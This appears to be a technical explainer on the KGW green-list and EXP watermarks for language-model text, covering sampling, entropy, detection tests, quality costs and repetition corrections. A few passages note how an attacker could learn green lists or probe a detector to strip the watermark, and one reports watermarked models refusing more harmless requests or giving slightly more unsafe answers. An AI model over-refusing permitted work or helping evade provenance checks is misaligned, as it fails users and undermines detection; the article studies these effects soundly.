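# The green-list (KGW) and exponential-sampling (EXP) watermarks for language models: how they work and how well they survive paraphrase and translation

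## How a language model picks words and how a watermark can be tested for

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. The company that runs the model adds the pattern as the model writes, and anyone with the matching secret key can later test a passage for it. Readers without the key see ordinary prose. Watermarks are meant to make it harder to pass machine text off as human, whether in a student's essay or in mass-produced propaganda. A provider could instead log every output and search the log, but the search results might reveal how other people had used the model. It could also train a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing, but this gets harder as models write more like people. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text now.

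Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, announced the watermark usually called EXP, for exponential sampling, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gave the talk in mid-November 2022 and posted it on his blog on 28 November. He sketched the idea and mentioned a working prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner, but did not give the general rule for choosing words. In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) at the University of Maryland, presented a complete scheme with a statistical test and experiments. This scheme is usually called KGW, after the paper's first three authors. The paper cited Aaronson's lecture and noted that details of his method were not yet available. Aaronson explained the rule that April in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

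### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, world!", which might split into four tokens: "Hello", the comma, "world" and the exclamation mark. The early LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000.

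At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ/θ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/θ)

Here lₖ is the logit of token k, and θ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

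Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of", and only four continuations are in play.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at θ = 0.5 | At θ = 1 | At θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.0 | 65.7% | 47.4% | 36.3% |
| coffee | 1.5 | 24.2% | 28.7% | 28.3% |
| water | 1.0 | 8.9% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| milk | 0.0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 13.4% |
| *Entropy* | | *1.28 bits* | *1.72 bits* | *1.91 bits* |

At a temperature of 1, the sentence ends in "tea" a little less than half the time, and a second run on the same prompt may well end in "coffee". As the temperature falls towards zero, the model ends up choosing "tea" every time, which removes the variation that both watermarks depend on.

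### Why a forced word carries no signal

The table's last row gives the entropy, which measures how uncertain the choice of token is. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses Shannon's definition, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, and explains it as the average number of random bits needed to draw a token. The entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has probability 1.

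Much ordinary writing has low entropy. Aaronson's example in the AXRP interview is "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT put more than 99% of the probability on "hill". With 99% on "hill" and 1% on one other word, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of "The quick brown fox" and the opening of a standard loop in computer code, and see two difficulties. People and machines complete such passages in the same way, so the words are no evidence of who wrote them. A watermark that pushed the model off the expected word would also spoil the text, for instance by replacing "Obama" after "Barack".

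Christ and colleagues point out that if a model has only one possible response to a prompt, any change to that response is noticeable, so the response cannot carry an unnoticeable watermark. Later theory has lowered the amount of entropy a watermark needs. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) construct schemes that work when a constant fraction of the tokens carry one bit of entropy each, but a token that is fixed in advance still cannot follow a keyed pattern.

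The entropy of the next-token distribution depends on the model as well as the prompt. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the paper on Google's SynthID-Text watermark, that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy. Training on human feedback and decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens can reduce it further. A detection rate measured on a small model from 2022 may therefore overstate how detectable the watermark would be on a much stronger model.

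### The key and the replay

In ordinary sampling the random numbers behind each draw are gone once the token is out. A watermark brings in numbers that someone with the key can compute again. They come from a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and some tokens and returns values that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from random ones. For the token at position t the input is usually the key K together with the h tokens just before it:

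rₜ = F(K, xₜ₋ₕ, …, xₜ₋₁)

Those h tokens are the context window. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one preceding token in their main experiments, and Dathathri and colleagues used four. Aaronson scored runs of five tokens, made up of four preceding tokens and the candidate.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) discusses the alternatives to computing the numbers from the preceding words. If the numbers never changed, the watermark would favour the same tokens throughout, which would bias the text and make the pattern easier to discover. If they changed with the position in the text, deleting one sentence would mean that the numbers no longer matched the text after it. Numbers computed from the preceding words stay the same when those words shift position.

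This is also why detection takes little compute. A detector with the key feeds each window of the text into the same function and recovers the numbers that were used when the model chose the next token. The test uses only these numbers and the tokens, so the detector never runs the model. Running it would not reproduce the original probabilities anyway, because they depended on a prompt that the detector normally does not have.

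Li and colleagues use a toy model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, to show that this is enough. Let p be the probability of token 0, and let the key supply a number r between 0 and 1. The software outputs 0 if r is at most p, and 1 otherwise. Since r is uniformly distributed, token 0 still appears with probability p, but small values of r now produce 0 and large values produce 1. The detector gives each token w the score (2w − 1)(2r − 1) and adds up the scores. A token's score is positive if the token is 1 and r is above 1/2, or if the token is 0 and r is below 1/2.

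Text written without the key averages zero on this score. Watermarked text averages 2p(1 − p) per token, which falls from 0.5 when the two tokens are equally likely to about 0.02 when p is 0.99 and zero when p is 1.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The detector tests whether a total score is too high to be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the text was produced without the key. It covers text written by a person, by an unwatermarked model, or by a model using a different key.

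Under the null hypothesis, each score in the toy scheme has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so for n tokens the detector computes z = total / √(n/3), the total's distance from zero in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a z at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. A z of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000. Watermarked text reaches an average z of 4 after 22 tokens when the two possible tokens are equally likely, but takes about 13,600 when one of them has probability 0.99.

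This calculation doesn't depend on the writer's style, which is an advantage over classifiers that can misjudge people who write unusually. It assumes that the keyed numbers are independent from one token to the next, but repetitive text breaks that assumption because the same window always yields the same numbers. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages under ten keys each and found many more false alarms than the usual formula predicted, with both KGW and EXP. Earlier studies had checked only about 500 unwatermarked texts, too few to detect this excess.

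A detector flags every text whose score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Researchers often report TPR at 1% FPR, which means they set the threshold so that the detector flags one in a hundred unwatermarked texts, then measure the share of watermarked texts it flags.

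An FPR of 1 in 100 is still high for some uses. A university that tested 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 students. *MarkTune* (2025) also reports results at an FPR of 1 in 10,000, where a KGW watermark on a small Qwen model is still detectable in 81% of texts.

Many papers report a different figure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing and 1 means it separates the two kinds of text perfectly.

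A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many watermarked texts at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of unwatermarked and watermarked texts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.95, but the threshold that only 1% of unwatermarked texts exceed lies at the centre of the watermarked curve, so the detector misses half of the watermarked texts. The AUC stays high because it averages the true-positive rate over every false-positive rate, and half of that range is above 50%, where no one would use the detector. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead. They were studying attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data, but the same argument applies to watermark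 detection.

The gap appears in measurements of watermarks even on unedited text. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, tested several schemes at their default settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On news summaries, EXP had an AUC of 0.944 and a TPR of 43.0% at 1% FPR. On long answers to questions, KGW had 0.996 and 89.8%, while SynthID had 0.935 and 17.3%.

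The ranking of two watermarks can also depend on the measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RMCW*, averaged results over clean text and six kinds of tampering. KGW and EXP had the same AUC, 0.809, but KGW had a higher TPR at 1% FPR, 67.6% compared with 57.1% for EXP.

### Where the key enters

KGW and EXP both use a key, a window of preceding tokens and a test of this kind. They differ in what they change when the model chooses a token, which is the probabilities in KGW and the source of randomness in EXP.

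In the cup of tea example, the model gives "coffee" a 28.7% chance at a temperature of 1. Under KGW, the key might mark "coffee" and "milk" as favoured at this step. The software raises their logits and then draws at random as usual, so "coffee" now has a better than 28.7% chance. EXP replaces the random draw with keyed numbers that determine the token, much as r did in the toy scheme. Across many keys, "coffee" still appears 28.7% of the time.

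In the AXRP interview, Aaronson said that changing the probabilities might degrade the writing, whereas pseudorandom sampling need not reduce its quality at all. KGW gives its operator finer control, though, because a larger boost to the favoured tokens strengthens the signal, at the risk of letting in unlikely words. Fernandez and colleagues note that the corresponding adjustment in EXP is the temperature, and raising it also flattens the model's own probabilities.

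## How the green-list watermark marks text

KGW changes the model's scores just before the software draws a token. The pseudorandom function computes a number from the key and the context window. This number seeds a random number generator, which shuffles the vocabulary and splits it in two. A fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest on the red list. The software then adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual. The context window changes at the next step, so the lists change too.

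The split between green and red tokens depends on the preceding token and the key, not on meaning or grammar. "Coffee" may be green after "of" and red after "the", and a new key produces a new split after each token.

### Banning the red list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a cruder version, the hard rule, in which the green and red lists are the same size and the software never picks a red token. Someone writing without the key would pick a red token about half the time. Their chance of avoiding red 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536, so a single sentence is enough to detect the watermark.

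The hard rule fails where one next token is far more likely than any other. After "Barack", a model puts nearly all its probability on "Obama", but half of all keys put "Obama" on the red list. With a window of one token, the list after "Barack" never changes, so a model using one of those keys could never write "Barack Obama". It would have to choose a token to which it had given almost no probability, then continue the text from that mistake. These gaps also make the watermark easy to discover, because certain pairs of tokens never appear, even when a user prompts for them.

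### Favouring the green list

The soft rule adds δ to the green logits and leaves the red tokens available. If pₖ is the model's own probability for token k, and P_G is the total probability of the green tokens, the new probabilities are:

p̂ₖ = e^δ pₖ / C if k is green

p̂ₖ = pₖ / C if k is red

C = 1 + (e^δ − 1) P_G

Dividing by C makes the probabilities sum to one again. The rule multiplies the odds of picking a green token over a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. When δ is 0, the probabilities don't change, and as δ grows, the soft rule approaches the hard one.

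Take the sentence "She poured a cup of" again, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a key that puts "coffee" and "milk" on the green list.

| Next token | List | Logit | Logit with δ | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | red | 2.0 | 2.0 | 47.4% | 14.6% |
| coffee | green | 1.5 | 3.5 | 28.7% | 65.4% |
| water | red | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| milk | green | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.4% | 14.6% |

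In this example, the watermark raises the chance of a green token from 35% to 80%. "Tea" was the most likely token before the watermark was applied, but it is now no more likely than "milk", which was the least likely. Some other keys would have put "tea" on the green list and raised its probability instead.

The same boost has much less effect when one word is far more likely than the rest. Suppose the model gives "hill" a 99% probability after "The ball rolls down the", and "hill" is red while every alternative is green. The boost lowers the probability of "hill" to 93%. If it had started at 99.9%, it would fall to 99.3%. The soft rule therefore usually keeps a word like "Obama", with a small risk of an odd word instead.

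### How many green tokens to expect

The strength of the watermark depends on how many green tokens it adds, and that depends on how open the model's choices are. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this openness with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a number m, the modulus, it is:

S(p, m) = Σ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ)

An unlikely token contributes almost its full probability to the sum, while a likely one contributes a smaller fraction of its probability, because that probability also increases the denominator. Spike entropy is therefore close to 1 when the model spreads probability over many tokens, and falls to its minimum, 1/(1 + m), when one token has all the probability.

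Write α for e^δ and set m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ). Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that if a text of T tokens has an average spike entropy of at least S*, then

expected green tokens ≥ T × S* × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the last factor is 0.88. This is the share of green tokens when the model chooses among thousands of equally likely tokens, because the boost raises the green list's total probability from 50% to 88%. When every token is certain, S* is at its minimum and the whole expression equals γT. A writer without the key would produce that many green tokens by chance, so the watermark adds none. In general, the watermark adds green tokens in proportion to how widely the model's probability is spread across tokens.

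The proof puts each token in turn on the green list and averages its boosted probability over every way of colouring the other tokens. By Jensen's inequality, this average is smallest when the other tokens share the remaining probability evenly, and that case has a simple formula. Summing over all the tokens gives the result.

The theorem gives a minimum, and the real count is usually higher. In the cup of tea example the spike entropy is 0.80, so the theorem guarantees a green token at least 70% of the time. The actual rate, averaged over the six ways of splitting four tokens in half, is 86%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. In texts of 200 tokens, where chance alone would give 100 green tokens, the theorem's minimum was 142 and the average was 159.5. The gap grows with δ. Under the hard rule every token is green, but the theorem's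 minimum in the tea example is still only 75%.

### What the boost costs in quality

Researchers usually use perplexity to measure how much the watermark lowers text quality. They run the text through a second, often larger model and average the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the second model assigning every token a probability of one in five.

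The boost does not harm text quality at either extreme of entropy. If one token has all the probability, the boost cannot change the outcome. If every token is equally likely, the boost affects which one appears, but any of them would be equally good. The boost lowers quality at intermediate entropy, when a few tokens are good, others are merely possible, and the green list happens to contain the merely possible ones.

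Kirchenbauer and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage at a single step. Averaged over random lists,

−Σ p̂ₖ ln pₖ ≤ (1 + (α − 1)γ) × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The left side is the average surprise of a watermarked token under the original model, and the sum on the right is the same quantity without the watermark. (Kirchenbauer and colleagues omit the minus signs from both sums, which makes the inequality point the wrong way.) The inequality holds because C is never less than 1, so the rule multiplies a green token's probability by at most α and never raises a red token's. A token is green a fraction γ of the time, so on average its probability grows by at most a factor of γα + (1 − γ), which equals 1 + (α − 1)γ.

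This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the factor is 4.2, so the average surprise in the tea example could rise from 1.72 bits to 7.2, but it actually rises to 1.81. The watermark's effect in practice therefore has to be measured.

Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, did so on a recent model, Qwen3-8B, which continued 500 web texts at temperature 1. The perplexity, computed with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, was about 5.4 without a watermark. The z-score measures how far the green count exceeds the count expected by chance.

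| γ | δ | Rise in perplexity | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.34 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6.91 | 15.5 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 11.2 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.01 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.63 | 11.8 |

A δ of 1 raises perplexity by about 5%, and a δ of 2 raises it by about 18% to 25%. At a δ of 5, perplexity nearly doubles or more than doubles, depending on γ. Raising δ from 5 to 10 adds little signal, because most tokens are already green, but it further degrades the text.

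The first measurements, on OPT-1.3B in 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. They showed the same trade-off, and a small green list with γ = 0.1 gave the best balance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found almost no loss of text quality with beam search, which builds several continuations side by side and keeps the most probable. This search could find wordings that were both green and natural. Chat systems generally sample one token at a time, so they do not get this benefit.

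Perplexity can miss damage that matters to users and pick up changes that nobody would mind. Tests on particular tasks show that the loss of quality varies. *BiMark* (2025), which proposes a rival watermark, includes KGW with δ = 2 as a baseline. The ROUGE-1 score for news summaries, which counts words shared with a reference summary, fell from 38.3 to 37.0. The BLEU score for translations, a similar measure of overlap, fell from 21.9 to 19.6. Translation may have lost more because a translator has less freedom than a summariser. In the 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had two older models answer trivia questions in a few words, and the share of exactly correct answers fell by just under four percentage points. They regard this as close to a worst case, since the watermark can only push the model away from the right word in a short factual answer.

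A model's free writing can get much worse even when its scores on exam-like tests fall only slightly. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to produce a KGW pattern by itself whenever it wrote French, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. Its accuracy on a French benchmark fell from 64% to 61%, but on French creative-writing prompts, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3 and an AI judge's rating fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Even with δ = 2, perplexity more than doubled. That is far more than Ceppi and Sanchez found with the same γ and δ, so some of the harm probably comes from the training and not the watermark. Hwang and colleagues reduced the harm by boosting only green tokens whose logits were already close to the highest, which excludes unlikely tokens like "milk".

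The loss of quality also depends on how short a text the operator wants to detect. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tuned each watermark to catch about 95% of texts across nine tasks, some with answers only two or three words long. Llama2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, then lost 62% of its average score under the soft rule and 64% under the hard rule. In open-ended tasks, GPT-4 preferred the model's unwatermarked answers to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, but with the soft watermark this fell below 1%. Catching such short answers takes a very large δ, which makes the soft rule almost as strict as the hard one. These results are therefore a poor guide to the loss of quality when a provider only needs to detect whole paragraphs and uses a δ of 1 or 2.

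The watermark may also disturb what a model learned in safety training. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested instruction-following models with up to 27 billion parameters. KGW reduced truthfulness in all four models in their main truthfulness test. Its effect on safety varied. Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, while Qwen2-7B refused fewer of them and gave slightly more unsafe answers. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the lists ignoring meaning. When a model would begin a refusal, the words it needs may be red and the words of a harmful answer green. EXP also reduced truthfulness, though by less, so KGW's shift in probabilities may not be the only cause.

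Verma and colleagues also tested a remedy. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, and a second model trained to rate answers picks the best. This brought truthfulness back to roughly its original level or higher, and the watermark remained about as easy to detect. Generating the extra answers takes more computing time.

### Which tokens choose the list

With a window of one token, the same green list applies every time a given word comes before the next token. Someone without the key can therefore recover much of the list for "the" by collecting enough output and counting which words follow it more often than expected. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that mapping every list by brute force would require submitting |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the window length. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens when h is 1,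 and each additional token in the window multiplies the number by 50,000. An attacker who wants only the lists for common words needs far fewer tokens.

A wider window makes the lists harder to learn, but one edit then changes more of them. The software must also turn several tokens into one seed. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) compares adding the tokens' ID numbers and hashing the sum, hashing only the token furthest back, and hashing each token separately and keeping the smallest result.

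The choice of window width and hashing method affects the text as well as the watermark's security. With a one-token window, a stronger watermark made the text more repetitive, presumably because the same word always favours the same next words. Wider windows gave more varied text. At the same width, using the smallest hash in the window to set the green list gave less variety than the other methods, probably because a token with a low hash sets the list for several steps in a row.

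Under the self-hash rule, a candidate token's green list depends partly on the token itself. To decide whether "coffee" is green, the software generates a list from the preceding tokens and "coffee", then checks whether "coffee" is on it. It generates a separate list to test "tea". Every candidate on its own list gets the boost of δ. The detector can repeat the check because the chosen token is in the text.

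In the first KGW paper, the rule chose tokens without sampling. The software went down the candidates from the highest logit and took the first green one. If that token's logit was more than δ below the top logit, the software used the top token instead, even though it was red. The follow-up paper extended the rule to ordinary sampling and recommended a window of four preceding tokens with the smallest-hash method. In its tests, this version produced text as varied as the simple one-token rule.

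Self-hashing is slow because the software shuffles the whole vocabulary once for every candidate token, so the usual implementation tests only the 40 likeliest tokens. Ceppi and Sanchez replace the shuffle with a separate keyed random number between 0 and 1 for each token, and call the token green if its number is below γ. The green list then varies slightly in size, but they prove that the standard test stays valid. Their version covers the entire vocabulary and runs more than 6,000 times faster than the original self-hash. In their measurements, the self-hash rule itself did not reduce text quality further. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, KGW raised perplexity by 1.29 with self-hashing and by 1.34 with a one-token window.

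### Green lists that leave the average alone

All these variants distort the model's probabilities, and averaging over many keys does not cancel the distortion. The soft rule shifts probability from likely words to unlikely ones. In the tea example, averaged over the six possible splits, the chance of "tea" falls from 47.4% to 42.0%, and that of "milk" rises from 6.4% to 8.0%.

A green-list watermark doesn't have to do this, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*. In their scheme, the key supplies a green list and a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. The software adds up the model's probabilities for the green tokens to get P_G. If ζ is at most P_G, it samples from the green tokens alone, in proportion to their original probabilities. Otherwise, it samples from the red tokens in the same way.

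With "coffee" and "milk" green, P_G is 35.2%. If ζ is 0.20, the software picks a green token, which is "coffee" 82% of the time and "milk" 18%. If ζ is 0.70, it picks a red one, which is "tea" 73% of the time and "water" 27%. Since ζ exceeds P_G in 64.8% of cases, the overall chance of "tea" is 0.648 × 0.731, or 47.4%, the same as before. Every other token also keeps its original probability, whichever tokens are green. The name comes from maximal coupling, a method in probability theory that makes two random draws from different distributions agree as often as possible. Here the two distributions are the model's own and the one under the hard rule.

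Green tokens are now no more common than in ordinary text, so counting them does not reveal the watermark. The signal is instead the link between each token's colour and ζ, since a token is green when ζ is between 0 and P_G and red when ζ is above P_G. The detector recomputes ζ from the key, adds ζ for each green token and 1 − ζ for each red one, and checks whether the total is suspiciously low. This is the earlier two-token toy scheme with "green" and "red" in place of 0 and 1, so a token the model is certain of again carries no signal.

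Xie and colleagues tested the scheme on the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini, using 200 questions from each of two datasets. With a two-token window and a false positive rate of at most 1%, it detected 97.5% of answers to finance questions, compared with 65.5% for KGW and 95.0% for EXP. On everyday questions, it detected 99.0%, compared with 91.0% for KGW and 100% for EXP. KGW ran with a δ of only 1, and a larger value would have narrowed the gap but somewhat reduced quality.

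The experiment does not show that the unbiased scheme produces better text than KGW at this mild setting. Xie and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each watermarked answer was to an unwatermarked answer from the same model. KGW scored slightly higher on finance questions, 0.82 against 0.80, and the two schemes tied at 0.72 on everyday questions. Two unwatermarked answers to the same question also differ from each other, so this measure may be too coarse to detect a small bias.

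The guarantee covers one token at a time and assumes fresh random numbers at every step, but a repeated phrase produces the same green list and the same ζ. The software still picks a token at random within the chosen colour, so the output can vary somewhat. EXP has no second random draw, and in the finance answers it repeated 18.6% of its two-token sequences, compared with 17.0% for the coupling scheme and 16.8% for KGW.

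## How the green-list watermark is detected

To test a text for KGW, the detector splits it into tokens with the model's own tokenizer. At each position it rebuilds the green list from the key and the preceding tokens, then checks whether the next token is on it. This gives two numbers, the number of tokens checked (T) and the number of green ones (G). The score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the green count expected by chance, and the denominator is its standard deviation.

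Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the test with a 36-token passage that OPT-6.7B generated with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Chance alone would give an average of 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The passage has 28, 19 more than expected, so its z-score is about 7.3 (the paper reports 7.4, with a p-value of 6 in 100 trillion). An unwatermarked answer to the same prompt had a z-score of 0.31.

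The detector flags a text when z is above 4, which corresponds to a nominal false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With γ = 0.5, a text containing only green tokens has a z of √T, so even the hard rule needs 16 tokens to reach the threshold.

The formula contains γ but not δ, so an operator could use a large δ in one product and a small one in another, and test both with the same detector. The method of adding the watermark can also change without changing the detector. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) adapted KGW to diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. These models often generate a token before the one preceding it, so the researchers had to redesign the boost, but they kept the detector.

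The detector doesn't need the model, so an operator could publish the key and let a social media platform run the test. But publishing the key would also help anyone who wants to remove the watermark. If the operator keeps the key secret, it has to run the test for others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the operator must then watch for users who submit many slight variants of one text, since changes in the result could reveal which words are green.

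### How much text the test needs

If a share g of the tokens is green, a text reaches a given z after about

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (g − γ)²

tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, this is 48 tokens when half of them are green, about 133 when 40% are, and 1,200 when 30% are. Halving the excess of green tokens makes the required text four times as long.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also measured the test's sensitivity on their 200-token OPT-1.3B texts from 2023, about 500 continuations of news articles generated with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A text of this length needs at least 129 green tokens to pass the threshold. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts.

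The average of 159.5 green tokens was far above the threshold. If every text had been average in entropy, or openness of word choice, the detector would have missed about one in two million. It actually missed eight of about 500, mainly because some texts had much lower entropy than others. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all the rest.

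They print two examples of such failures. In one, the model continued an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, and the text scored 2.4. In the other, it reproduced a quotation from a sports article almost word for word, presumably because it had memorised the article in training. The model wrote the same words with and without the watermark, and the watermarked text scored −1.13, which means it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

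A weaker boost makes the choice of threshold matter more. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the detector caught 77% of texts at a threshold of 4 and only 50% at 5. With δ = 2, raising the threshold to 5 reduced detection only slightly, to 97.8%.

The 98.4% figure is a poor guide to how well the test works on a chatbot's answers. Fernandez and colleagues tested Guanaco-7B, an early chat model, on 1,000 everyday prompts with γ = 0.25 and a one-token window. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector caught 41% of answers with δ = 2, 77% with δ = 3 and 88% with δ = 4. Their threshold was somewhat stricter than the one behind the 98.4% figure, and the answers averaged only about 150 scored tokens. The model also sampled only from the most likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.8, so its choices were less random than OPT-1.3B's.

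The strength of the watermark signal also depends on the kind of text. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared three models on news, encyclopedia articles, medical papers, patents, legal documents and computer code. The signal was weakest in code and also weak in legal documents, probably because both follow strict forms. The chat-tuned model, Vicuna, had the lowest scores on most kinds of text. Short factual answers carried almost no signal. When Llama-2-7B-chat answered 1,000 trivia questions, its average z was 0.47 with the watermark and −0.07 without it.

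### Repeated phrases

Repetitive text breaks the test's assumption of independence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama". If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from one random draw.

Suppose someone writes a 300-token shopping list in which a line break followed by a dash occurs 50 times. With γ = 0.25 and a one-token window, a quarter of all keys make the dash green after a line break. Under those keys, the list has about 112 green tokens instead of the expected 75, which gives a z-score of 5, and the detector would flag the human-written list as watermarked.

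Fernandez and colleagues found a real case on Wikipedia, in a short article about a genus of thrips, a small insect. A long run of line breaks follows the sentence on the genus. KGW's detector gave this unwatermarked text a p-value of 10⁻²¹, far stronger evidence of a watermark than in the 36-token example.

A wider context window makes the p-values more reliable because longer sequences repeat less often. But Fernandez and colleagues estimate that the window would have to be much longer than eight tokens before the p-values became reliable, and one edit would then change many green lists.

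It is better to count each combination of context window and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in the first paper. The detector then scores "Barack Obama" only the first time it appears, so the repeats add nothing to G or T. For the shopping list, this lowers z from 5 to about 0.1.

Skipping repeats can also help the detector find watermarked text. Phrases that a model keeps repeating usually had few likely alternatives, so counting the repeats mostly weakens the signal.

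Fernandez and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that skips a token whenever its context window has appeared before, even if the token is different. For example, this rule would score only the first word that follows "the" in a text. Counting each combination of context window and token once keeps more tokens, so it catches more watermarked texts.

### Exact p-values

Even without repeats, the p-value calculated from the z-score is only approximate. The calculation treats the green counts of unwatermarked texts as normally distributed, which is inaccurate for short texts, especially when γ is well below one half. In those cases, high counts are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

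If every token is green with probability γ, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compute the p-value directly:

p = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = G to k = T

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T tokens are green. For the 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, the exact p-value is about 5 in 100 billion, which is hundreds of times larger than the published figure but still overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

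The difference between the exact probability and the normal approximation matters more near the threshold. At 36 tokens and γ = 0.25, a z above 4 requires at least 20 green tokens. The exact chance of that in unwatermarked text is 9 in 100,000, three times what the approximation gives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the same effect in their follow-up paper. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 should correspond to a threshold of 3.09, but on short texts they needed one close to 4.

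The exact test doesn't correct for repetition, so a detector also needs a separate correction for it. When Fernandez and colleagues combined the two, the false-positive rates in their million Wikipedia tests matched the theoretical rates for every window of at least one token.

A smaller problem is that the colours of two tokens under the same green list are not independent, because KGW puts exactly a fraction γ of the vocabulary on each list. In the cup of tea example, two of the four tokens are green. If "coffee" is one of them, the chance that "tea" is also green falls from one in two to one in three.

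This affects a text whenever different words follow the same context, as happens constantly after "the". The green counts then vary slightly less than the formula assumes. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) gives the correction. If the detector scores m different tokens after one context, their green count has variance

mγ(1 − γ) × (|V| − m) / (|V| − 1)

where |V| is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 12 different words after "the", the last factor is 0.9998, so the correction is tiny.

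Gloaguen and colleagues remove the dependence by making each token green with probability γ, separately from the others, as Ceppi and Sanchez do in their faster version of the watermark. The binomial test is then exact if the detector also skips repeats. Gloaguen and colleagues agree that this makes almost no difference in most practical cases, because real vocabularies are large.

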